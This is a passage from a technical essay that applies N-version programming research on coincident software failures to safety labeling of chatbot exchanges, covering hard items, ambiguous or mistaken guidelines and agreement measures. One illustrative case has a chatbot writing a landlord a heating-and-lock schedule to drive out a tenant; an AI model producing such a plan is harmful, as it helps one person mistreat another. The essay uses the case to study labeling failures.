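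These counts depend on the test inputs. The researchers had drawn the radar coordinates evenly from −100 to 100. In *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (Shape of Code, 2026), Derek Jones reran four of the programs on points that tended to lie closer together. Three of the four failed more often, up to 3.9 times as often. Changing only the random seed moved the counts by around 10–20%. The 1986 coordinates ranged from −40 to 40, in an uneven distribution that, according to Knight and Leveson, people at Boeing considered realistic. The 1,255 coincident failures in 1986 and the 429 in 2026 therefore don't show whether people or agents share more errors. A developer who measures D for two labeling teams will face the same problem, because the result depends on how many hard items the sample contains.

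Jones also looked at 14 programs that each gave exactly 421 wrong outputs, in a slightly different set of programs from the paper's. For Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026), he ran two of them on new random inputs, and their counts no longer matched exactly. With one seed, the first program failed 374 times and the second 372 times. He suggests that their coding mistakes are slightly different. If so, that difference did almost nothing to make the programs fail differently.

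### "Hard or ambiguous"

The abstract of *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* attributes many of the shared failures to places where the specification is "particularly hard or ambiguous", and the introduction attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The researchers' analysis of the faults provides much stronger evidence for difficulty than for ambiguity.

The failures concentrate on conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are often the same, but they differ when the triangle is long and flat. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If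 the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle gives the wrong answer.

The condition in the specification, that the points "cannot be contained within or on a circle", has only one sensible reading. The geometry in the faulty programs was wrong. The researchers describe this fault and most of the smaller ones as implementation errors. The smaller ones include a wrong formula for a radius and a missing check on the number of points. The 27 programs that never failed were written from the same specification.

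Their evidence of ambiguity concerns conditions 3 and 10, which compare an angle with a limit. Three points form two angles, one on each side, which add up to 360 degrees. The reference program measured the smaller angle, while programs by one Gemini model measured the larger one and compared it with a different limit. The two methods always agree with exact numbers but sometimes disagree in very close cases when comparisons use six digits, and the researchers then counted the Gemini programs as wrong.

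According to the specification's glossary, the angle depends on the direction of rotation and "Either can be used in this problem". The text is therefore clear about which angle to use, though the researchers call it ambiguous. But the two angles aren't quite interchangeable once programs round their numbers. The Gemini programs made a choice the specification allowed and failed because the reference program had made the other one. A labeler can fail in the same way when a guideline permits two answers and the reference label records only one.

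The researchers propose using shared failures to find and refine ambiguous passages automatically. This could be useful, since failures that cluster on one condition show an editor where to look. But in their own data, the largest cluster would have led the editor to an unambiguous sentence.

### The same problem in labeling

The labeling counterpart of the circle condition is an item that a clear rule covers but that takes specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning to judge. Suppose the guideline given to Teams A and B says that advice to exceed a medicine's maximum daily dose is harmful, and lists 4,000 mg as the adult limit for paracetamol. A tenant with the flu asks the chatbot what to take. The chatbot recommends two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, plus a sachet of a branded cold remedy at bedtime.

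The tablets come to 4,000 mg, exactly the limit. The sachet adds 1,000 mg of paracetamol, which the chatbot doesn't mention, so the total is 5,000 mg and the answer is harmful under the rule. A labeler who checks each product separately will find nothing wrong with either. Like the circumcircle, this shortcut gives the right result most of the time and fails on a particular kind of case. If both teams label the answer as part of a common sample, there is a good chance both will pass it.

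Other items require patience rather than special knowledge. A tenant writes that he would love to break his landlord's legs. Twenty messages later he asks whether a certain park has security cameras, then asks for a friendly note inviting the landlord to meet him there at night. A rule against helping someone plan an attack covers the conversation, but a labeler has to connect the three messages to see that. Hurried labelers on any team will tend to judge the request for the note on its own.

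Rewriting the guideline would not make these items easier. A second author working alone would presumably look up the same dose limit and word it differently, and Team B's labelers would still add up the doses wrongly. A pharmacist on one of the teams would help more, as would extra time per item or a tool that lists the ingredients of branded medicines. These measures can also reduce shared errors if only one team gets them, because that team will catch items the other misses.

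A new guideline could help if it taught the method, for instance by telling labelers to add up the amounts of the same ingredient across all the products mentioned. Knight and Leveson could likewise have warned their programmers about the two cases of a straight line. But the improvement would then come from the added instruction, which the developer can give to both teams at once. A separate author might think of that instruction, but so could a pharmacist reviewing the existing guideline.

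Hard items are also difficult to find with ordinary quality checks. A lead who writes the answer key for the paracetamol item without adding up the doses will mark the wrong label as correct. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who write software tests make similar mistakes. Small random checks also usually miss rare errors. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a team that mislabels the same proportion of items would have the same chance of passing a random audit of 200.

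A developer who finds an item that both teams got wrong can test whether the item was hard or the guideline was unclear. The simplest way is to give two pharmacists the item and the same guideline and ask them to explain their answers. If both add up the doses, reach 5,000 mg and call the answer harmful, the guideline was clear enough and the labelers needed help. If the pharmacists agree on the total but choose different labels, and each can point to a sentence in the guideline that supports the choice, the wording is unclear.

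## Ambiguous and silent parts of a specification

The paracetamol answer had a correct label that any careful pharmacist could find. Other items have no such label because the specification is ambiguous or silent about them, so the labeler has to choose one without clear guidance.

Two messages from angry tenants show how ambiguity differs from difficulty. The guideline given to Teams A and B defines a threat as a statement of intent to injure an identifiable person. The first tenant writes, "On Friday you'll get what Dave got." Ten messages earlier, he described how he broke Dave's jaw. A labeler has to read the whole conversation to see the threat, but anyone who does will reach the same answer. The second tenant writes, "Whoever comes for the rent on Friday is leaving in an ambulance." One labeler decides that the target is identifiable because the landlord always collects the rent himself.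 Another finds no name or description and decides that the target is not identifiable. Neither has misread the guideline, and more time would not settle their disagreement.

Labelers can also disagree when the guideline doesn't cover a case. Suppose a tenant asks the chatbot to translate a Polish message from her landlord, and the translation includes the words "I will break your arms." The guideline exempts fiction and lawful warnings but does not mention translations. A labeler who applies the definition literally will mark the answer harmful, while one who notices that the tenant is the victim will probably mark it acceptable.

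A label on a difficult item is wrong if it differs from the answer the rule gives. When an item is ambiguous, the rule gives no single answer until someone with authority picks one, so the reference label records that person's decision.

### What testing left behind

Knight and Leveson had cleaned up their specification before the 1986 experiment. Other researchers used rougher specifications and traced many shared faults to them. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, calls the specification the "hard core" of the N-version approach because every version starts from it. He expected its ambiguities and omissions to push teams toward related faults even if the teams worked independently. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends diverse programming but warns that it does not "avoid errors in the interpretation of the specification" (quoted in Van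 der Meulen, 2008, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*).

In an experiment known as KFK, three teams wrote a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor from the same specification, each in a different programming language. According to Bishop, 12 of the 104 faults found were specification faults. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them related to the specification. If all 18 were among the original 104, testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults (91%) but only two of the 12 specification faults.

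Bishop names incompleteness and ambiguity as the main defects in such specifications. These defects led programmers to make wrong design choices, sometimes the same wrong choice. He cites ten cases in the KFK experiment where two of the three versions shared a fault.

Ordinary tests miss these faults because the person who decides what the correct output is usually works from the same text as the programmer. Programmers notice a typing error because the program doesn't do what they intended, but a program based on a misreading does exactly what they intended. If the tester reads the passage in the same way, the program passes. If the specification omits a case, the tester may not think to include it. Even a program that has passed every test can contain such an error. When researchers compared the supposedly perfect programs from the PODS project with newer versions, they found a common fault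 that came from an incorrect acceptance test.

### Twenty navigation programs

The NASA experiment with 20 programs, which did not fail independently, also shows how widely an ambiguity can spread and how testing can remove it. Teams of two programmers wrote the programs, which estimated an aircraft's acceleration from sensors, some of which might be broken. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that 60 programmers took part, including those who later tested and corrected the programs.

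An early report on the faults, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, counts 61 distinct faults, seven of which affected more than one program. It describes most of these seven as trivial and easy to detect with proper testing. Only two were difficult, and specification ambiguities caused both.

Later testing revealed more faults, about 80 in total. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) sorts them by cause. It defines a specification fault as one that can be traced directly to ambiguous wording, mistaken content, typing errors or omissions in the English document.

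In the most widespread fault of this kind, 15 of the 20 programs did not calculate certain values for sensors that had already failed when the program started. Vouk and McAllister attribute this to unclear and possibly ambiguous wording, combined with the programmers' limited knowledge of the application. When all their variables started at zero, most of these 15 programs wrongly declared that the whole system had failed and returned an acceleration of zero.

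Another unclear passage led to two misreadings. Each program had to find broken sensors by checking whether readings from different faces of the instrument agreed along the edges between them. Seven programs carried out the procedure when two or three of these checks failed, and two others did so when one, two or three failed. The researchers counted both misreadings as specification faults.

Many programs can share a fault even when the specification is clear. Eleven of the 20 programs failed to limit some of their input to 12 bits, although the specification explicitly required it. Vouk and McAllister conclude that about half of the teams did not compare their code with the stated requirements. They also found that shared faults often had more than one cause. Counting both main and contributing causes, 11 of these faults involved communication problems such as unclear wording, 14 involved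 gaps in the programmers' knowledge, and 14 involved incomplete analysis. A fault can be counted more than once.

The 20 programs still contained the faults described above after passing 75 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran a second stage, certification testing, with 1,201 test cases, and had 20 new programmers correct the errors. This stage removed every specification fault. Over 900,000 further test cases revealed more programming mistakes but no new specification faults.

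The testers had an advantage that may explain why this success seems to contradict the KFK result. The programmers' questions during development had exposed many problems in the specification, and the researchers added all the clarifications and amendments to it before the second stage. The new tests therefore checked the programs against a better specification than the one the programmers had started from. The researchers also had a carefully checked reference program, although inspection found a fault in it too. More tests based on the original wording would probably have removed fewer misreadings.

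After amending a guideline, a developer can have labelers relabel the items that the amendment affects. Auditors using the original guideline would approve most of the old labels.

### Questions and answers

The NASA clarifications came through a channel that N-version projects set up deliberately. Avizienis describes a coordinating team that writes the specification, collects the programming teams' questions, consults experts and replies. The programming teams may not talk to each other, and they communicate with the coordinators only in writing. The coordinators can send an answer to just the team that asked or to every team. They keep the messages so that, if two programs are later found to have related faults, someone can check whether an exchange spread the mistake.

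The number of questions teams ask depends heavily on the quality of the specification's first draft. Bishop reports an average of about 150 questions per team in the NASA experiment, which would be some 3,000 from 20 teams, and says the coordinator became overloaded. In a later experiment, the average was 11. Lyu and He (1993) explain in *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* that the 15 student teams in that experiment worked on an automatic landing program from the revised specification of an earlier project. The two experiments set different problems, so the difference in questions can't be attributed to revision alone.

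The channel seems to remove ambiguity. In the earlier landing experiment at UCLA, which first used the full procedure, Bishop counts only two shared specification faults among 93. Illegible text caused one, and the other arose because a team did not respond to a change in the specification. After the organizers corrected the procedure, the project with 11 questions per team had no specification faults left after acceptance testing, partly because that testing was much more extensive than in earlier experiments.

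But a broadcast gives every team the same answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose Team A passes messages like the rent collector's because they contain no name, while Team B flags them. The developer has 400 such exchanges. The request filter, trained on Team A's labels, learns to let them through, but the answer filter, trained on Team B's, learns to stop them. Then Team A's lead asks the coordinator what "identifiable" means, and the coordinator tells both teams that the message must contain a name or a description. Team B changes its labels, and after retraining, both filters miss all 400.

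| Coordinator's answer | Request filter (A) | Answer filter (B) | Harmful exchanges that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Misses them | Stops them | 0 of 400 |
| Correct, sent to both | Stops them | Stops them | 0 of 400 |
| Wrong, sent to both | Misses them | Misses them | 400 of 400 |

The table assumes perfect filters. It also omits the consistent rule and working request filter that the developer gains from a correct answer. Even so, harmful messages reach the user only in the row for a wrong answer. A wrong answer also removes a disagreement that someone could have noticed, and the resulting agreement looks like success.

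Replying only to Team A would keep a wrong answer out of Team B's labels, but it would leave Team B to guess, and Team B may be the one misreading the passage. A developer could ask both teams how they read the passage before sending the answer. If their readings differ, the coordinator learns that the passage is ambiguous and can consult an expert on that type of harm. Dating each answer lets the developer find and relabel everything the teams labeled under a mistaken one. The FAQ sheet and regular training sessions in the Aegis2.0 project served as a channel of this kind, so the same precautions apply to them.

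Even a correct answer to a question about the specification can introduce errors. Vouk and McAllister list confusing replies to programmers' questions as a cause of shared faults. The NASA project also changed a requirement after development had ended, altering where programs should call a voting routine. All 20 programs had to be changed, and nine implemented the change incorrectly, either calling the routine in the wrong place or misusing the values it returned. A labeling team can similarly misapply a new exception it receives by email, for example by exempting all messages that quote a threat when the exception covers only translations.

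The channel also depends on somebody asking. A labeler who is unsure about "identifiable" will write to the coordinator, but if everyone on a team is certain that it requires a name, nobody will ask.

Some questions need an answer only so that everyone does the same thing. Bishop gives the example of a railway signaling system that can safely stop either of two trains, as long as separate programs agree on which one. In labeling, a message that both threatens and insults a landlord might fit two categories. If both lead to a block, it hardly matters which one the coordinator chooses, so broadcasting the choice carries little risk.

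### When an ambiguity shows

Comparing teams' answers can reveal an ambiguous passage if the teams read it differently, but not if they all choose the same wrong reading. In the NASA specification, comparison could reveal one of the two unclear passages but not the other. Vouk and McAllister's lists of faulty programs make it possible to count how many of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty programs would have shared a misreading.

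| Unclear passage | Programs that misread it | Pairs with the same misreading | Pairs that differ | Pairs with no misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which failed checks count | 7 one way, 2 another | 22 | 113 | 55 |
| Values for a failed sensor | 15, all the same way | 105 | 75 | 10 |

A developer comparing two programs picked at random would have had a good chance of noticing the first problem. For the second, the two programs were more likely to share the misreading than to differ. The counts exclude other faults, and two programs based on different readings of the passage will produce different outputs only on inputs that involve it.

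The contrast probably arose because one gap had an obvious answer. Calculating values for a broken sensor seems pointless, so most programmers skipped it, but nothing similar suggested how many failed checks should count. Labeling guidelines have both kinds of gap. Labelers may well disagree about what "identifiable" means, but most will take "a statement of intent" to require explicit words. They will then approve a message to a landlord that reads, "Your kids finish school at 3:15. Nice walk home through the park." If the guideline was meant to cover implied threats, both teams will make the same mistake.

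Suppose two teams interpret a passage independently, and each has probability q of adopting the wrong reading. They disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and both are wrong with probability q².

| Chance of the wrong reading (q) | Teams disagree | Both wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 1% |

The first and last rows have the same rate of disagreement, so a developer who sees the teams differ on 18% of such passages can't tell from that number whether most of the agreed labels are right or wrong. Low disagreement is reassuring only if there is another reason to think the common reading is the intended one.

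Additional readers help, up to a point. For N programs that fail independently and have only two possible outputs, Vouk and McAllister give the chance that a comparison detects a failure as

1 − [qᴺ + (1 − q)ᴺ]

When q is 90%, the chance that readers do not all agree is 18% for two readers, 41% for five, and 65% for ten. These figures assume that the readers choose independently. Ten labelers who took the same training course may count as little more than one independent reader.

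Majority voting works in the opposite direction. When most labelers misread a term, voting makes the labels more consistent but less accurate. Suppose 70% of labelers favor the wrong reading of "identifiable". Two labelers working alone would both get the item wrong 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. If each team instead has three labelers who vote, each team is wrong 78% of the time, so both teams are wrong 61% of the time and disagree 34% of the time.

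The developer can avoid this by keeping the individual votes and examining the cases where they disagree. Bishop compares software testing studies that searched for faults by running several versions of a program against each other. In a repeat of the PODS tests, the researchers analyzed all three programs whenever they found a difference, and they found 31 of 33 faults. Two other studies counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified it, and they detected 18 of 27 and 123 of 270 faults. Bishop thinks this difference in procedure may partly explain the gap, because a majority vote can reject the one program that is right.

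### Rules that hide the ambiguity

Some safety datasets set a default label for unclear items. AILuminate treats ambiguous content as benign, and Aegis2.0 counts "Needs Caution" items as safe. A default is practical because every item needs a label, but it has the same effect as broadcasting an answer to a question that nobody has studied. Labelers who would have split over the rent collector's message now all label it acceptable, and the final dataset does not show their hesitation.

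If a project keeps an option such as "Needs Caution", the developer can use the raw data to count how often annotators choose it for each category and each sentence of the guideline. A cluster of these labels around "identifiable" suggests that its definition is unclear, even if the default gives every item the same final label. The counts reflect only doubts that annotators have, so they won't reveal the gap around implied threats.

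Ambiguities in a policy can also go unnoticed when language models read it. Two copies of one model will usually interpret a vague rule the same way, so comparing them reveals little. Four different models given the same policy in the same prompt, as in the 2026 Omni-UBench project, are more likely to disagree. But if most people would read a passage one way, models trained on human writing may well read it that way too.

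Models can also reveal a choice that the specification leaves open and people have overlooked, as the Gemini programs did with the two angles in the 2026 replication. But a developer will notice it only by reading the failed answer alongside the specification, because the score shows only that the answer failed.

The CoPE team's method has a model label the same content under two wordings of a policy, so it needs no second reader. If the label changes when "identifiable person" becomes "person whom the recipient could recognize", the first phrase did not convey the intended meaning. But the person who writes the second wording must understand the policy, because if they share the common misreading, both versions will contain it.

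Asking labelers for more than a label can expose misreadings even when their labels agree. Vouk and McAllister found that testing programs against other versions was more effective when more of the output was compared. In one set of tests, eight programs gave the same wrong value for a yes-or-no variable that reported the system's status, while no more than six agreed on the same wrong acceleration. Because a label is also a yes-or-no value, labelers could add the sentence of the guideline they relied on, the person they think the message is aimed at, and one change that would reverse their decision.

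With these answers, the developer could also examine items the teams agree on. Suppose that both pass the message about the children's walk home. A labeler on Team A writes that it "has no statement of intent", and one on Team B writes that it "would be a threat if he said what he was going to do". Both labelers read the guideline the same way, but the guideline's author can see clearly from the second note that they assume a threat must be explicit, and can say whether that was the intention.

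## Mistakes in the policy itself

Labelers can read a clear guideline correctly, agree with each other and with its author, and still choose the wrong label for the harm the guideline addresses. The mistake is in the policy, so every team that follows the policy makes it.

Suppose the guideline given to Teams A and B defines harassment as repeated unwanted messages, and tells labelers to mark an item acceptable if it fits no category. A landlord can control a flat's heating and door lock from his phone. He asks the chatbot for a two-week schedule that turns the heating off at unpredictable hours of the night and changes the door code while his tenant is at work, so that she "gets the hint and moves out". The chatbot writes it. The schedule contains no messages or threats of injury, so both teams label the exchange acceptable. The people who wrote the taxonomy hadn't thought of harassment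 through household devices. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that predefined taxonomies are hard to keep up to date as new harms appear. If the guideline hadn't told labelers how to mark items that fit no category, some of them might have asked about the case.

A policy can also forbid too much. To stop burglars, the same policy bans asking or explaining how to open a locked door without the key. A mother writes that her toddler has locked himself in the bathroom, and the chatbot explains that many bathroom locks have a slot on the outside that she can turn with a coin. Both teams label the exchange harmful, as the clause requires.

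### Two standards for a correct label

A developer can count errors in these exchanges by either of two standards. By the policy standard, a label is correct if it follows the policy and the guideline. By the purpose standard, a label is correct if it serves the developer's purpose in writing them, which here is to protect people without blocking harmless requests. Both teams labeled both exchanges correctly by the policy standard and incorrectly by the purpose standard.

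The choice of standard also changes how independent the teams look. In the earlier example of 100,000 items, two teams with independent error rates of 5% shared 250 errors when errors were counted against the policy. Now suppose the policy gives the wrong result for 1,000 of the items, 400 like the heating schedule and 600 like the locked bathroom. Labelers get these items wrong when they follow the policy and right when they depart from it by accident.

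| Items, judged by the purpose standard | Number | Wrong labels per team | Wrong in both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gives the right result | 99,000 | 4,950 | about 248 |
| Policy gives the wrong result | 1,000 | 950 | about 902 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,900 | about 1,150 |

A policy mistake that affects 1% of the items raises each team's error rate only from 5% to 5.9%, but it more than quadruples the number of shared errors and raises the dependency factor D from 1 to 3.3. The mistake causes 78% of the shared errors. A developer who takes the reference labels from the policy will miss this effect and conclude that the teams fail independently.

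Some researchers use the policy standard on purpose. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict one another so that it would learn to follow whatever policy a user supplied. They write that whether the resulting labels are wise is "immaterial to the training process". This makes sense for a general tool, but if a developer gives CoPE a mistaken policy, CoPE's labels will repeat the mistake.

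The purpose standard is harder to use because people disagree about harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of this disagreement to "value pluralism", meaning that labelers with different backgrounds and values have different views of what is harmful. The paper adds that value pluralism is hard to separate from ambiguity, since clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values. If a tenant asks for a song that calls landlords parasites, one developer may ban it as dehumanizing and another may allow it as satire. Their disagreement alone doesn't make either rule a mistake.

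Showing the case to the people responsible for the policy can help tell a mistake from a difference in values. They would presumably say they never intended to ban advice about a locked-in toddler. The test is limited because people who share a wrong idea of the harm will defend a rule based on it. If they believe that turning off the heating is merely rude, they may need evidence from tenants before they see a mistake.

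### What agreement measures

Developers often judge labels by how much labelers agree, a well-established practice in content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, write that researchers can trust conclusions from such data only after showing that the data are reliable.

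In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Klaus Krippendorff divides reliability into three parts. Stability means that one reader gives the same labels on a second pass. Replicability means that different readers, working separately from the same written instructions, give the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. Accuracy is the strongest evidence of the three, but trusted standards are rarely available, so he recommends measuring replicability.

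Replicability tests whether other people can follow the same instructions and get the same labels. Researchers use a separate term, validity, for whether the labels capture what they are supposed to. An instruction to mark every message with an even number of words as harmful would produce nearly perfect agreement but useless labels.

Krippendorff lists "uncommon prejudices" and ambiguous or inappropriate instructions among the things that lower replicability. Disagreement reveals a prejudice that only one labeler has, but not one they all share or an inappropriate instruction they all follow. If every labeler applies the clause about locked doors, agreement on the toddler case is 100%.

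He also warns that agreement becomes deceptively high when readers discuss how to interpret the instructions, settle doubts by consensus or receive undocumented training. The group training in the Aegis2.0 project and the TWGuard annotators' discussions could have had this effect. In our example, a labeler on Team A might object that the heating schedule is plainly cruel. Her lead would reply, correctly, that it fits no category, and she would change her label, leaving no record in the data that anyone had noticed the problem.

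Trying to raise agreement can introduce policy mistakes. Chakrabarti and colleagues required policies that people could apply with an agreement score of at least 0.9 out of 1. To help reach that score, they left out criteria that would require labelers to infer an author's intentions or judge whether a claim is true. But the landlord's schedule is harmful because of the landlord's intention, and the same schedule would be sensible in an empty flat. A developer who keeps revising a guideline until labelers agree may remove the criterion that separates the harmful schedule from the harmless one.

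### Comparisons and test sets

Testing program versions against each other also misses any error that they all share. The method is still attractive because nobody has to work out the right answers in advance and the tester can automate most of the work. Susan Brilliant and Knight examined the method in a preliminary study in Knight's 1987 report.

Brilliant and Knight did not dismiss the method, because faults that caused failures on exactly the same inputs were very rare among the 27 programs. Usually two faults overlapped only partly, so each could be revealed by a comparison on inputs where the other program was right.

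Comparing teams is much less likely to reveal a policy mistake, because the mistake affects the same items for every team. On the 600 items about locked doors, Teams A and B differ only when one of them slips, which happens on about 57 items if each team slips 5% of the time. A reviewer who checks those 57 against the clause will change each "acceptable" label to "harmful", replacing the only labels that serve the policy's purpose.

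The CoPE team ran a kind of comparison test by labeling the same texts under two wordings of a policy and manually reviewing only the texts whose labels differed. This saved a great deal of time, but two faithful wordings of the clause about locked doors would give the text about the toddler the same label, so nobody would look at it again.

A separate test set can reveal errors that a comparison misses, but only if its labels are better than the ones under test. Knight and Leveson suspected that test writers repeat programmers' mistakes. That risk is greater here, because anyone who labels a test set under the same policy follows the same mistaken instructions. Knight and Leveson also point out that the UCLA programs had one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance and another among the five faults that later testing found. Five faults are too few to prove anything, but one would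 expect this pattern if testing removes individual slips more easily than shared errors.

The developer could borrow a test set from someone who used another policy. However, many public test sets combine several criteria into one "safe" or "unsafe" label, and Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, show why a good score on such a set may be weak evidence about a particular harm. They separate three criteria: appearance covers offensive or explicit wording, intention covers whether the author favors the harm, and demonstration covers usable methods or details in the text. The landlord's request contains no offensive wording and no method, but its intention is hostile. It would probably be safe under the appearance and demonstration criteria and unsafe under the intention criterion, and all three labels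 would be correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested four language models on four datasets. On a sample of social media comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% of those that the dataset's combined labels marked as unsafe, but only 25% of those that violated the intention criterion. Its answers under that criterion were still 92% correct, because few comments violated it.

The 25% is a rough figure. The researchers lacked human labels for each criterion across the full datasets, so they used GPT-4.1 to score each text on six features and converted the scores to labels using fixed thresholds. For the intention criterion, these labels matched those of an existing OpenAI dataset 75% of the time. Whatever the exact figure, a filter could do well on a borrowed test set full of insults and still let every heating schedule through.

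### Rules and personal judgments

All these checks ask labelers to apply the policy. A developer can also ask people what they think of an item without showing them the policy. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive labeling and the second descriptive labeling. Prescriptive labelers apply the one belief that the guideline sets out, while descriptive labelers give their own judgments and the dataset records how those judgments vary. They argue that most earlier datasets followed neither approach consistently. They consider neither better in general, but a company that needs models to enforce its content policy, like our developer, needs prescriptive labels.

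They also ran an experiment in which 60 people, randomly divided into three groups of 20, marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group relied on their personal feelings, and another followed detailed guidelines. A control group judged whether each post was hate speech using only a short definition. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

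| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines raised agreement a lot, while the short definition produced no more agreement than personal judgment. The experiment measured agreement, not correctness, so it doesn't show whether the guidelines were good. Equally detailed guidelines with a bad rule could presumably have produced similar agreement.

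Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive labeling as a call to action, because either the labelers misapplied the guideline or the guideline was inadequate. A policy mistake that every labeler follows causes no disagreement, so it can't be found this way. But they also point out that a written guideline makes the belief it encodes visible, so people can challenge it. This would help with policy mistakes if developers published their guidelines, which many don't.

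Descriptive labels could serve as a check on prescriptive ones. The developer would show a sample of exchanges to people who have never seen the guideline and ask whether each exchange would help someone mistreat another person. If nearly everyone says yes to the heating schedule but its policy label is "acceptable", the developer should reread the policy.

The check is expensive because personal judgments vary. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the range of beliefs about a single text takes dozens of labelers, if not hundreds. They cite a study of toxic language that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. A developer would have to choose the texts carefully, perhaps starting with ones from decisions users have complained about.

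Labelers usually don't keep track of which guidelines they relied on, so *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) describes a method that records which ones apply to each item. With such a record, the 600 items about locked doors would all appear under one clause, and an editor who read ten of them would probably see the problem. The 400 heating schedules would be harder to find, because they would appear under "fits no category" with tens of thousands of harmless messages.

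Oesterling and colleagues infer each labeler's rules from the labels instead of asking for reasons, since people's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable. They had a language model list the safety-relevant words and phrases in the BeaverTails dataset, and condensed the list into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". For each labeler, they then fitted a simple model that predicts a label from the concepts in a text. In tests with language models as labelers, the fitted models matched more than 80% of the labels.

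The method separates three reasons for disagreement: misunderstanding the task, ambiguous wording and different values. If all the labelers follow the same mistaken clause, the comparison shows no difference. An editor could still read the rules that all the labelers seem to use and notice one that bans too much. An omission would be harder to notice, because the models treat a text as safe unless it contains a concept that points to harm. If texts about heating controls never appeared in BeaverTails, the list of concepts may not cover them.

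### One edit and every label

When the developer corrects a policy mistake, the correct labels change for every team at once. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately changed labels by changing the policy when they built CoPE's training data. They wrote a moderate policy for each area of harm, then four stricter or more permissive versions of it. In some areas they also made small edits, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. After each edit, they relabeled the same texts with a GPT-4-based tool and reviewed the differences by hand. Some texts switched between violating and permitted. Each moderate policy that went through both steps produced about 15 to 25 versions.

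Our developer might now narrow the clause about locked doors to cover only entry without the occupant's permission, which would make the 600 lockout items acceptable. Until someone relabels them, each team's errors by the policy standard rise from 5,000 to 5,540, and their shared errors rise from 250 to about 790. D rises from 1 to 2.6, even though no labels have changed. The old labels already contained these errors by the purpose standard, and the edit makes them errors by the policy standard too.

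The developer also has to relabel the test set. Suppose the set has 10,000 items, including 60 lockouts, all labeled under the old clause. A filter that applies the new clause perfectly will score 99.4%, while one that applies the old clause perfectly will score 100%. An engineer who trusts the test set could mistake the correction for a fault and undo it.

Edits can also make a policy worse. Suppose the developer wants to end arguments about whether a threat's target is "an identifiable person", and changes the phrase to "the person who receives the message". Labelers find the new wording easier to apply, and they agree more often. But after both teams relabel their data, a tenant's message to his landlord that reads "Raise the rent and I'll break your son's legs" is acceptable in both datasets, because the son doesn't receive it.

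## How much a second guideline can reduce coincident errors

An independently written second guideline can stop Teams A and B from sharing a misreading of an ambiguous phrase, but it does little to prevent shared errors on a hard item such as the paracetamol answer. The overall reduction in shared errors depends on how many items of each kind the teams label, and it can be calculated with two models from software reliability research.

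### Two models of failing together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers writing programs to the same specification. The difficulty function θ(x), which they call the intensity of coincident errors, is the proportion of these programmers whose programs fail on input x. In labeling, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen team mislabels item x.

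Now pick two programs separately at random. On any one input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². On a randomly chosen input, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Var, the variance, measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term on the right is the product rule. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, and separately written programs will on average fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

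Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that don't affect each other. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25, because the condition affects both coins.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps that each fail 10% of the time. If the risk is 10% in every situation, both pumps fail together 1% of the time. If all such pumps fail in one situation out of ten and none fail in the others, both fail together 10% of the time, so the second pump adds no protection.

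Failures can be strongly dependent even when no single input is very hard. In a hypothetical distribution from Eckhardt and Lee, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. Each program fails on roughly two inputs in 10,000. The formula then gives a dependency factor D of about 145. Eckhardt and Lee calculate that a majority vote would need 17 such programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion inputs, compared with five under the product rule.

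The result holds whatever makes some inputs harder than others, whether ambiguous wording or difficult geometry.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from one population. In Littlewood and Miller (1989), *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, teams may use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and if one team uses method A and the other uses method B,

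P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

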